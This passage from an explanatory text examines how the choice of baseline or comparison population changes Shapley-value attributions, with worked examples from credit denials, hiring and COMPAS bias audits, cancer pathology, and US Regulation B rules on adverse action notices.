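*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) adapts the neutral-prediction method from integrated gradients to Shapley values. The background again consists of real cases whose predictions are close to the model's average, and the same data and model always produce the same background. By contrast, redrawing an ordinary random sample of 100 digit images changed the attributions by about 10 percent of their typical size, and two draws shared about 92 percent of the ten most important pixels.

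That is much milder than the disagreement over credit data, so the case for a fixed background is stronger in some applications than in others. Hentschel also acknowledges that retraining the model or collecting new data can still change the explanation, and that there may be few real cases near the average prediction. The whole population and the near-average cases have the same mean prediction, but the whole population includes references far above and far below it, as in the bicycle example. Hentschel's more important contribution is the argument that the choice between them should depend on the question being asked rather than on computing time.

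### Which population, and when

A lender could draw its sample from the data that trained the model, from everyone who applies (a comparison that US credit rules also mention), or from its current customers. Take the applicant from the earlier example with 60 percent utilization, one late payment and a five-year file, and the same formula, risk = 0.5 × utilization + 10 × late payments − 2 × file age. Suppose that the lender has recently attracted younger applicants, and that its customers borrow less than applicants do because it turned the heavy borrowers away:

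| Population | Average utilization, late payments, file age | Utilization | Late payments | File age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50, 0.4, 10 | +5 | +6 | +10 |
| This year's applicants | 50, 0.4, 6 | +5 | +6 | +2 |
| Current customers | 35, 0.2, 9 | +12.5 | +8 | +8 |

Each population puts a different reason first, and an analyst could reasonably describe any of them as "our data".

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, found a similar change in real credit data. They explained the model's prediction for a borrower who had defaulted, although that prediction was close to the median. When they compared the borrower with all borrowers, monthly income mattered most. When they compared the borrower with other defaulters, past payments over 90 days late and revolving credit mattered more than income, and the contribution of revolving credit changed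 sign. Comparing with borrowers who had repaid gave much the same result as comparing with everyone, since most borrowers repay.

Their other example concerns a goalkeeper's market value. His reflexes raised it a lot when the baseline was all footballers, most of whom never need a goalkeeper's reflexes. They raised it less when the baseline was other goalkeepers, and lowered it when the baseline was the most valuable goalkeepers. Woźnica and colleagues recommend the last comparison for a player who wants to know what to improve.

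According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data or the full data set as the background makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. If the distributions can differ, whoever picks the sample can make a feature look less important than it is.

Populations also drift, and an outdated background sample may go unnoticed because the model's accuracy, the usual warning sign, may not fall. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examines fraud data whose inputs changed over time, but a classifier trained on the earliest period showed no significant loss of performance in any of four later periods. A lender that checked only accuracy would have no reason to replace its background sample, even if its idea of a normal applicant were years out of date.

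One response is to keep replacing the sample with recent cases. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared this with a static background and two other adjustments, and found that the moving sample improved the year-to-year stability of explanations most consistently. But explanations that are stable across the population can still change for an individual. In the table above, replacing the training data with this year's applicants changes the main reason from file age to late payments, although neither the model nor the record has changed. Two people with identical records who apply a few years apart could therefore get different explanations. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to compare each person with other applicants at the time, but confusing if they think it describes the lender's policy.

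### Choosing the population by purpose

Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that no population is right for everyone, because the best explanation depends on who wants it and what for. The person asking specifies a contrasting outcome (such as approval), any features that the references should share with the explained case, and how the remaining features may vary. These choices define a "relevant subspace", which serves as the reference distribution.

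The method then uses decision theory to choose among candidate subspaces. For each candidate, it computes Shapley values and works out what the person would do after seeing them, given their beliefs and how much they value each outcome. It keeps the subspace whose attributions lead to the action with the highest expected benefit. Watson makes this a fifth axiom, rationality, and proves that only one attribution method satisfies it together with the usual four. As with the earlier uniqueness theorems, much of the choice is made before the proof applies, because someone has to supply the goals, the beliefs and the list of candidates. Watson deliberately leaves that list to depend on the context.

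In one example, a loan applicant named Ruth has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, but the bank requires 0.74. The average in the data is 0.70. Attributions against the whole population would therefore explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she failed. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about twice their average, then counts clearly against her, and she could ask for a shorter loan.

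Ruth's gender and marital status each get a contribution of exactly 0. Any feature she shares with all the references must get 0, so the zeros are not evidence about whether the model discriminates. Her age, which the references matched less closely, has the largest negative contribution (−0.168, against −0.115 for the loan's length). The comparison gives Ruth usable advice, but an auditor would need a different comparison to check for discrimination.

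Different goals can even reverse the order of the reasons given for two identical cases. Bert and Ernie have the same medical measurements and the same high predicted risk of worsening diabetes, but Bert won't give up bread and pasta, and Ernie won't give up meat. Watson therefore chooses a different subspace for each. Body mass index ranks first for Bert, with 94.9 against 29.2 for blood pressure, while blood pressure ranks first for Ernie, with 66.9 against 42.6 for body mass index. This makes sense as dietary advice, but it is odd as an explanation of why the model predicts a high risk, because their food preferences were never among its inputs.

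People may choose whatever population supports the conclusion they want. Watson's audit of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how the criterion can encourage this. In the audit, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue. Watson assigns suing a value of 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it isn't, and assigns not suing a value of 0. Suing has an expected value of 2 if the defendant thinks bias is 50 percent likely, and 3.2 if a new reference class makes bias seem 70 percent likely. The criterion therefore selects the class that makes bias seem more likely, even if the program is fair.

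Watson offers three replies. Sometimes no case meets the conditions, so people can't always find the comparison they want. When few cases meet them, the estimates will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should show this. Since people will disagree about the right conditions, they should state them openly. The first two replies give little protection in a large data set, where many convenient populations also contain plenty of cases. The COMPAS comparison, for example, had 356 defendants. Disclosure is more useful, because a judge who knows that the references were defendants aged 33 or under, with at least one prior offense and a below-median risk score, can ask whether it is fair to compare this defendant with them.

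## Tests with baselines drawn from one group or from similar cases

When the baseline is drawn from one group, a trait that the explained case shares with the whole group receives no attribution. A past bankruptcy, for example, can't appear as a reason for a denial if every comparison case also has one.

Some analysts draw the baseline from cases similar to the one being explained, so that only the remaining differences need explaining. Others use an advantaged group, usually to look for discrimination, or cases with the opposite outcome, such as approved applicants when explaining a denial. These choices can overlap, as when an analyst picks approved applicants who resemble the declined one.

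### Similar cases

Sudjianto and Burakov compared two baselines using simulated credit records. They trained a model to predict default, declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants, and explained each decline against 50 people from the passing band. For one baseline, they drew the 50 at random from the whole band. For the other, they took the 50 most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's decision trees sorted the two people into the same final branch. They treated related fields, such as credit limit, balance and utilization, as a single feature.

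The applicant with the recent serious delinquency came from this simulation. The contributions below are in log odds of default, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

| | Applicant | 50 from the whole band | 50 most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
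| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including three other features | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Delinquency still gets some credit in the last column because the similar people don't match the applicant exactly. All of them had an account at least 30 days late, but only 40 percent had one 90 days late, as the applicant did.

The total gap hardly changes, because everyone in the band scores within 0.3 of the cutoff, so any attribution that delinquency loses must shift to other features. It shifts to revolving credit because people with a bad payment history can pass only if they are safer in some other way, and these people used much less of their available credit.

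Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. Across all the declined applicants they examined, switching to similar references changed the leading reason for 32 percent. The leading reason went from delinquency to revolving credit for 11 percent, and the other way for 5 percent. The mean contributions changed much less. Delinquency's fell from 0.85 to 0.74, and revolving credit's rose from 0.42 to 0.46.

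Errors in the model affected the explanations less than the choice of references did. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the equation that generated the defaults, so they could explain each decline with that equation as well as with the model. When both explanations used the same references, the leading reason was the same for 93 percent of applicants. Choosing a different comparison group could therefore change more of a lender's explanations than greatly improving its model would.

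Using similar people as references also removed a strange reason from the explanation. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but file age counted against the applicant when the references came from the whole band, whose oldest accounts averaged less than seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made new files less risky for people who use a lot of credit. The contribution of file age disappeared when the references were similar people, whose files averaged 15 years old.

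A lender may not have enough similar cases to use. In the real home-equity data that Sudjianto and Burakov also examined, the passing band held only 45 to 76 people. The 30 people most similar to an applicant would have been between two-fifths and two-thirds of the band, too large a share to be a meaningful selection of peers.

It can also be hard to say what makes these people similar. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, criticize TreeSHAP because its definition of similarity depends partly on the outcomes the trees were trained to fit. They find such similarity hard to explain, and think that in a high-stakes case people will want to know who was in the comparison group. The same objection applies to choosing references by shared branches, since two applicants then count as similar when the model sends them down the same branches. A rule such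 as "the same age group and the same number of late payments" is cruder, but an applicant can understand and dispute it.

Sudjianto and Burakov's main proposal, conditional weight of evidence, assesses each characteristic by comparing the applicant with people who match on everything else. Suppose 10 percent of people with the same other characteristics default, but 20 percent of those who also share the applicant's use of revolving credit do. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit gets a weight of 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25. For the applicant in the table, delinquency had a true weight of 2.01 and revolving credit 1.05, so both raised the odds of default.

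These weights can't determine which passing group to use, because they measure how much a characteristic reveals about default, while the attributions divide a difference in score. They also show an extreme form of the shared-trait effect. If a file records the same late payment twice, each entry adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a weight of zero.

### An advantaged group

Auditors who suspect discrimination have reason to compare people with the group that does best. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) audits software that scores job applicants. The audit changes an applicant's protected traits (sex, race and being over 40 or not) to the privileged group's values, leaves qualifications such as education alone, and scores the applicant again. The shift is the original score minus the new one, so a woman who would have scored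 10 points more as a man has a shift of −10. The audit flags a decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cutoff.

Barach considers setting the protected traits to their population averages instead, but rejects the idea, arguing that a decision that used no protected information could then show a nonzero shift merely because the applicant differs from the average. This is a mistake, because a trait the scorer never uses produces no shift from any baseline. Barach's own formula for a linear scorer multiplies each protected trait's distance from its baseline value by the trait's weight, so if the weights are zero, the shift is too.

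The baseline does change who counts as the departure from normal. Suppose a scorer takes 10 points off every woman's score, and a third of the applicants are women:

| Baseline | Shift for men | Shift for women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | −10 |
| Average applicant | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| Woman | +10 | 0 |

Men and women differ by 10 points in every row. The difference counts as a penalty for women if the baseline is male and as a bonus for men if it is female. The baseline also affects which decisions the audit flags. Suppose the cutoff is 60 and a man and a woman each have qualifications worth 65 points. The man scores 65 and advances, while the woman scores 55 and doesn't. The audit flags the woman's rejection if it uses a male baseline and the man's acceptance if it uses a female one.

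This suggests a better argument for the privileged baseline, which is that auditors want to find the people who lost out. The baseline also fits the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to detect adverse impact by checking whether a group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The advantaged group's treatment then serves as a prescriptive norm, a standard for how everyone should have been treated.

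Barach ran the audit on scorers trained on the Adult Income data, where a high income stands in for advancing to the next stage, and on COMPAS data about criminal defendants. If the baseline values are the ones the scorer favors, switching to them can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so no shift should be positive. The COMPAS results fit this prediction, with an average shift of 0.00 for White defendants and −1.21 for Black defendants. On the income data, however, the average shift was +7.49 for men and −7.95 for women, which looks more like the middle row of the table.

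The flagged decisions show the same problem. On the income data, 8.0 percent of decisions flipped when applicants were given the supposedly privileged values, but only 0.9 percent changed from rejection to acceptance. The other 7.1 percent must have changed from acceptance to rejection.

Age is the most likely explanation. Barach codes people over 40 as disadvantaged because age discrimination law protects them, but older people tend to earn more, and a scorer trained to predict high incomes would probably have learned this. Changing a 50-year-old man's age to the under-40 value would then lower his score and give him a positive shift. But Barach defines the privileged group as the one with the higher rate of favorable outcomes, which would make the over-40s the baseline. The software may instead have measured shifts from the average. Barach standardizes the features, which puts the average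 at zero, but the COMPAS result counts against this explanation.

The itemized explanations probably use the average as their baseline. Barach lists each protected trait's contribution as its weight times its value, which equals the difference from the privileged group only if that group is coded as zero. For one rejected applicant, the listed contributions of the three protected traits add up to −21.5 points, while the measured shift is −38.1. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the list comes from a linear approximation of the scorer, but the two numbers the applicant sees may also use different baselines.

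Barach's tests can't show whether the privileged baseline is the right one. Reviewing only the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55 percent of the harmed applicants, but the paper defines "harmed" using the same baseline. Reversing every flagged decision on the income data raised women's selection rate from 8 percent of men's to 45 percent, still far below 80 percent. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected traits. The audit compares a woman with a man who has the same education, so it can't detect any disadvantage that affected her education.

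### The opposite outcome

A healthy patient is the obvious comparison for a diseased one. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that detect cancer in microscope scans of tissue slides. The scans are so large that software first cuts them into patches. To explain why a network classified a slide as containing a tumor, Vu and colleagues use patches from 30 tumor-free slides as the baseline.

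They reject a baseline of zeros because zeros may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal representation. They reject the average patch because it favors the more common class. They also reject patches drawn at random from all the slides, which may come from other tumors and so make the tumor in the explained slide stand out less. This last problem is the shared-trait effect, and a tumor-free baseline avoids it. Such a baseline is explicitly a norm, since healthy tissue is how the body is supposed to be.

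Every method that needed a baseline got the same one, so the experiments compared methods and don't show that this baseline produces better explanations. A plain gradient, which has no baseline, did about as well as integrated gradients from the tumor-free baseline. On breast cancer slides, the two scored 0.893 and 0.891 with one network, and 0.961 and 0.962 with another. Vu and colleagues' method, which tracks how far the network's output moves from its output for the baseline, scored 0.950 with the first network and 0.965 with the second.

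The test also depends on the opposite class. It starts with patches from opposite-class slides and replaces them with patches from the explained slide, beginning with the highest-ranked. A method scores well if the network gives the right diagnosis after few replacements. This favors methods that look for differences from the opposite class.

In other experiments, Vu and colleagues used an opposite class that was also diseased, comparing one type of lung cancer with another and doing the same for kidney cancers. An opposite-class baseline is a norm only if the opposite class is what people would ordinarily expect. Pathologists don't consider squamous cell carcinoma the normal condition of a lung, so here the baseline is only a foil in Lipton's sense. The explanation should highlight what distinguishes the two cancers and give less prominence to signs of malignancy that both share. That helps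 someone choosing between the two diagnoses, but it could mislead someone who expects the highlighted areas to show the whole tumor.

In lending, the opposite class is everyone the lender approved, from people who barely passed to people with flawless records. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) recommends comparisons with a well-known reference point, such as a "perfect candidate", because people without technical training can understand them easily. In its test with California house prices, explanations were very similar whether the background was a random sample, a *k*-means summary or all 16,512 training examples. A background generated to match the lowest house price produced a quite different explanation.

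A perfect candidate is an easy baseline to understand, but a poor guide for someone who only wants to pass. The applicant in the earlier example has 60 percent utilization, one late payment and a five-year file. If the perfect candidate has 20 percent utilization, no late payments and a 25-year file, then utilization contributes 20 points, the late payment 10 and file age 40. The main reason for the denial is then that the applicant's file is less than 25 years old. When the baseline was the average of the passing band, the main reason was the late payment.

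*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* favors an approved reference near the cutoff because a denial notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with someone far above the standard shows this less clearly. One of the methods described in US credit rules also uses applicants near the passing score.

### When the group shares a disadvantage

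Using similar cases as the baseline often removes distractions from an explanation. The goalkeeper in Woźnica and colleagues' example learns little from being told that his reflexes are better than a striker's. A newborn's heart may beat 140 times a minute, which would be alarming in a resting adult. If the baseline is other newborns, a heart rate that is normal for the child's age won't appear in the explanation as a sign of illness.

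The same method can hide an injury. Suppose a coal miner has lost a quarter of his lung capacity to dust, as have most of his coworkers. If a clinic compares him only with other miners of his height, his lungs look normal. Matching on height removes a harmless difference, but matching on occupation hides the damage. An attribution treats the two traits alike, and which one hides damage can't be told from the records, so whoever chooses the group has to know this already.

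When the references are peers who passed, a shared disadvantage can even look like a personal failing. Suppose a lender computes risk as half the utilization percentage, adds 20 points for anyone who lives in a certain neighborhood, and declines anyone who scores above 30. A resident with 60 percent utilization scores 50. Two approved applicants score exactly 30:

| Reference | Utilization | Lives in the neighborhood | Utilization's contribution | Neighborhood's contribution |
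|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved outsider | 60% | No | 0 | 20 |
| Approved neighbor | 20% | Yes | 20 | 0 |

If the lender uses the neighbor as the baseline, the declined applicant learns that she uses too much credit, even though an outsider who uses just as much gets the loan. The neighbor had to use far less to offset the penalty and get approved, and the baseline makes that low utilization the normal amount.

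Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant was in much the same position, since the similar people who passed had worse payment histories than the rest of the band and used less credit. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but most people would accept missed payments as a reason to treat a borrower as risky, and would not accept an address. A peer group is therefore easier to defend when its shared trait is an acceptable reason for treating its members differently.

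Mase and colleagues developed the cohort Shapley value, which uses similar cases without fixing the shared traits from the start. It is a form of conditional filling that uses only real people and the predictions they received. It starts with everyone in the data and narrows to people who match the explained person on one feature after another. Race gets credit if the average prediction changes when the group narrows to people of the same race, even if the model never uses race. Using real records also protects an audit from a known trick. Mase and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm made unfair predictions for real people but passed as fair because of its predictions for artificial records, which combined features from different people.

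Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, applied the method to COMPAS predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants. COMPAS did not use race as an input. They counted a prediction of reoffending as 1 and any other prediction as 0. On average, race contributed +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for White defendants, and within each group its contribution had the same sign for every defendant.

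These averages also depend on who was in the data. When the baseline is the average over all defendants, the contributions of race must balance out across them. About 60 percent of the defendants were Black, so the overall average was closer to theirs, and White defendants appear to depart from it more. With Barach's White baseline, applied to a different model of similar data, the entire difference instead appeared in the contributions for Black defendants.

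Narrowing the group can also expose a disparity. When Mase and colleagues looked only at people who had not reoffended, they found a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants. That group included people of different races, so race could still make a difference. If all the references had been Black, race would have received a contribution of zero for a Black defendant.

Mase and colleagues acknowledge that giving credit to an unused variable is controversial. Such credit would be bad advice for someone trying to change their score, since changing an unused variable has no effect on it. The variable may also be standing in for something else. The COMPAS analysis divided ages into only three groups and prior convictions into five, so some of the credit for race may reflect differences in age or criminal record within those groups. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS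 is fair, and say that experts in the field should help decide which people and variables to include.

The choice of variables can also make race look less important than it is. Closely related features share the credit, as being male and lifting well did under conditional filling in the mover-hiring example. If four features always occur together, each gets a quarter of the credit. An auditor who includes several close proxies for race to be thorough could therefore find only a small contribution from race itself.

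A lender accused of discrimination would have an incentive to choose whichever comparison group hides it. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), areas such as credit lending have no clear criteria for choosing the right data set. Reporting two comparisons would make a disadvantage harder to hide. In the neighborhood example, comparing the applicant with an approved neighbor shows what she would have to change to get the loan next time, and adding an approved outsider shows that she has to make that change only because of where she lives.

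## The comparison cases used in explaining credit denials

US regulators have had to decide which comparisons a lender may use to explain a credit denial. In 1982, the Federal Reserve Board issued an interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It concerned lenders that score applications, typically by adding up points for each factor. The Board described acceptable methods as ways of finding where the applicant "fell furthest below a norm".

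The Board accepted two norms. A lender could use the average points for each factor among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, such as those who scored between 200 and 205. The lender could also use the average points among all applicants, an option the Board added after public comment.

The Board couldn't describe how to select reasons without specifying a comparison group. This matters more than its use of the word "norm", which here means an average and doesn't imply that the Board thought applicants ought to resemble either group.

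### Two permitted comparisons

On a scorecard, both methods are feature attributions. Let *s*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) be the points an applicant earns on factor *j*, and let *D* be the comparison group. The applicant's shortfall on that factor is

$$\text{shortfall}_j=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[s_j(r_j)\big]-s_j(x_j)$$

Because the points are additive, each shortfall is the average baseline Shapley value over *D*, with its sign reversed because a high score is now good. The shortfalls add up to the group's average total minus the applicant's total. The lender averages points rather than characteristics, so it never has to score a hypothetical applicant with 0.4 late payments.

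Suppose that the passing score is 200 and an applicant scores 185:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Passing-band average | All-applicant average | Shortfall against passing band | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 66 | 70 | 6 | 10 |
| Credit utilization | 45 | 59 | 50 | 14 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 38 | 58 | −2 | 18 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 40 | 39 | 42 | −1 | 2 |
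| Total | 185 | 202 | 220 | 17 | 35 |

The applicant's main problem is utilization when compared with people who narrowly passed, but a short credit history when compared with all applicants. Listing more reasons wouldn't remove the disagreement. The applicant has slightly more points for length of history than people who narrowly passed, so a lender that used them as the comparison would have no grounds for mentioning a short history.

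### The rules in 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B in 2011. Its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, still includes both comparisons but no longer uses the word "norm". Comment 9(b)(2)-5 refers to the factors on which the applicant's score "fell furthest below the average score" for one group or the other. A lender may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

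That last permission is broad because the two approved methods don't produce similar results in the table, so a third method could closely match one and contradict the other. The CFPB also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason for a denial. For the two rules to be consistent, which factors count as principal reasons must depend on the comparison the lender chose. Length of history would then be a principal reason for one lender but not for another, even if both had the same scorecard and applicants.

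Lenders have a reason to stay close to the two named methods. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability.

The statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice, can be very brief. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can omit the comparison case and leave readers to supply their own.

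Some parts of the interpretation don't depend on a comparison group. A lender that automatically declines anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason, even if most of its applicants have one. The norm is the lender's own rule rather than an average. Reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank couldn't cite Alice's credit, which it never checked. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

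Two recent changes affect the rules around the notice more than the notice itself. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). They included a 2022 circular that had made clear that lenders owe applicants accurate reasons for credit decisions, however complex the algorithm, and a 2023 circular on the proper use of the CFPB's sample notices.

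The official interpretation was not among the withdrawn documents, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains. However, the CFPB's acting director wrote in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. He added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

The other change came in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. It removed the effects test, under which people could challenge a neutral-looking lending policy because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB argued that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorize such claims. The Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary, which includes the July amendments, still contains both comparison methods.

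The change makes the neighborhood example from the previous section matter more in practice. A lender still can't penalize a neighborhood because of its residents' race, which the commentary treats as a prohibited basis. But if the penalty has another rationale, its unequal effect is no longer enough to violate Regulation B (though the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act). An applicant has to know about the penalty to question it, and a notice based on a comparison with approved neighbors wouldn't mention it.

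### A reference that is better than most applicants

Points on a scorecard simply add up, but in many newer models the effect of one factor depends on another. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for explaining such models. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has three steps:

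1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Find the difference in log odds of default between the declined applicant and the reference.
3. Divide the difference among the features using baseline Shapley values, treating closely correlated features as one.

The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons. The arithmetic works with any reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss several:

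- the maximum value of each feature, or close to it, which they call a common practice
- a percentile of each feature, such as the median, which they consider more reasonable
- the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant
- the nearest boundary point that the applicant could reach by changing only certain features

A baseline near the maximum values compares the applicant with an ideal one. Suppose the scorecard in the table allows at most 80 points for payment history, 70 for utilization, 90 for length of history and 45 for inquiries. The applicant is 50 points short of the maximum for length of history and at most 25 short on anything else, so length of history is given as the main reason for the denial. But people who narrowly passed are on average 52 points short on length of history, so the lender would be explaining the denial by a factor on which the applicant did slightly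 better than they did.

For their own illustration, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers and trained a neural network to predict default. They declined anyone with a predicted risk above 25 percent and took the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference. They explained two declined applicants, with these contributions in log odds:

| Features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
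|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Overdue accounts | 0.00 | 4.48 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The reference applicant has a predicted risk of 1.6 percent, or −4.12 in log odds. The approval cutoff is −1.10, and the denied applicant, with a predicted risk of 29.4 percent, is at −0.88. The denied applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the explanation divides up the full 3.24 difference from the reference applicant. About 93 percent of that difference lies between the cutoff and the reference applicant, so most of the explanation concerns a level of safety the lender didn't require.

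The reference has no overdue accounts, no recent inquiries and a longer credit history than average, but its balances are almost exactly average. About half of its credit cards have balances above 50 percent of their limits. The first declined applicant's cards look similar, which helps explain why utilization receives almost no attribution. A reference can therefore be ideal on some features and ordinary on others even if no one intended to treat them differently.

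The nearest point on the approval boundary seems more relevant, since it shows the smallest change that would lead to approval. Nair and colleagues warn that the boundary is itself an estimate, and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. In a linear model, there is a more serious problem. If the applicant is *g* points over the cutoff and each feature has weight *w*ᵢ, moving straight to the boundary gives

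$$r_i=x_i-\frac{g\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \phi_i=w_i(x_i-r_i)=g\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The shares don't depend on the applicant's own values, so every declined applicant gets the same ranking of reasons, based only on the weights. With the earlier formula's weights of 0.5 for utilization, 10 for late payments and −2 for file age, late payments account for 96 percent of every denial, even for applicants who have never paid late and whose nearest boundary point has a negative number of late payments.

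A lender could forbid impossible values or measure the features in other units. New units can change which feature comes first, but if the values are unrestricted, the same feature still comes first for everyone. Comparing applicants with averages of real people in the passing band avoids this problem, because each applicant's shortfall then depends on their own record.

### The argument for a reference near the cutoff

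Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega use the Wells Fargo procedure as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that the setting favors an approved reference close to the cutoff, for three reasons:

- A notice explains why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, so the comparison should reflect the standard for approval.
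- One of the two methods in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.
- Notices should educate applicants about where they fell short of approval.

The argument from approval is strong, but it supports any approved reference, including the very safe borrower in Nair and colleagues' illustration. The size of the gap between applicant and reference is a reason to choose a reference near the cutoff. An explanation of the denial should account for the applicant's distance to the cutoff, and a reference near the cutoff adds little to that distance.

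The argument from the regulation is weaker, because the same comment equally allows comparison with the average of all applicants, an option the Board added after hearing from the public. The CFPB's text shows that a reference near the cutoff is acceptable, but not that regulators prefer it.

The educational argument depends on which people near the cutoff the lender chooses. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, comparing declined applicants with the most similar members of the passing band, instead of the whole band, changed the leading reason for about a third of them. Both groups were equally close to the cutoff, so closeness can't determine which comparison an applicant would learn more from.

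Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress also expected notices to make discrimination less likely, because lenders would have to explain their decisions. A reference near the cutoff may not serve this purpose. In the neighborhood example, both approved people scored exactly at the cutoff, but only the comparison with the outsider revealed the penalty.

So the argument gives lenders good grounds for rejecting references far above the cutoff, but leaves them a wide choice among those near it.

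### All applicants or attainable targets

The average of all applicants has some advantages over the passing band. It doesn't depend on the cutoff. With the passing band, if the lender raises the passing score from 200 to 220, different people narrowly pass, and an applicant whose record and score haven't changed might get different reasons. The full set of applicants is also much larger than the band, so its averages are more stable.

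Comparing an applicant with all applicants can also reveal a weakness that everyone near the cutoff shares. In the points table, the applicant loses 18 points relative to the average applicant for a short credit history. A comparison with the passing band doesn't show this loss because people in that band have short histories too. Someone who wants to know how their record compares with other people's, rather than why they missed this loan, would learn more from the larger group.

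But comparing with all applicants can fail to produce a reason for a denial. Suppose a strict lender declines most people, and the average applicant earns 45 points on each of four factors, or 180 in total. An applicant with 46, 46, 46 and 47 points scores 185, still short of the 200 needed for approval. This applicant is above average on every factor, so the comparison identifies none of them as a reason for the denial.

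On a scorecard, the passing band can't fail in this way. Its average total is at least the passing score, and a declined applicant's total is lower. Because each total is the sum of the points for each feature, the applicant must score below the band's average on at least one feature. This is a better reason to prefer the passing band than its place in the regulation, especially for lenders that decline most applicants. Merrick and Taly's Lending Club example showed a milder version of the same problem, in which three features seemed irrelevant until accepted applications were used as the reference.

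The target could also be one the applicant could reach, as Nair and colleagues suggest when they limit the changes to certain features. An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows why this might matter. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5.

The baseline Shapley value, computed against a reference with none of these problems, splits the 4-point joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and utilization. A notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, even though lowering utilization alone would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either listed problem. If the utilization figure in the applicant's credit report were wrong, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

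Shanklin and colleagues present this as a difficulty with Shapley values, but a different baseline also solves it. Nobody can lengthen their credit history overnight, so let the reference have the applicant's own short history and none of the other problems. Utilization then gets the full 4 points, and the notice lists utilization and delinquency:

| Reference | Short history | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
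|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history only | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

The drawback is that credit history can no longer appear, although it contributed to the denial. That may conflict with the CFPB's rule against excluding a principal reason. The rule doesn't limit the notice to things that applicants can improve. The CFPB's example of a reason that lenders must disclose is "age of automobile", which an applicant can't change without buying another car.

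Ranking each factor by how much the score would change if the lender corrected only that factor isn't a general solution either. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this method assigns no importance to either of two factors when each is enough for a penalty, as with the earlier applicant who had both a bankruptcy and very high utilization. A lender could instead give the legally required reasons and list advice about attainable changes separately, so that neither list has to be distorted to serve both purposes.

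### Baselines in software and in practice

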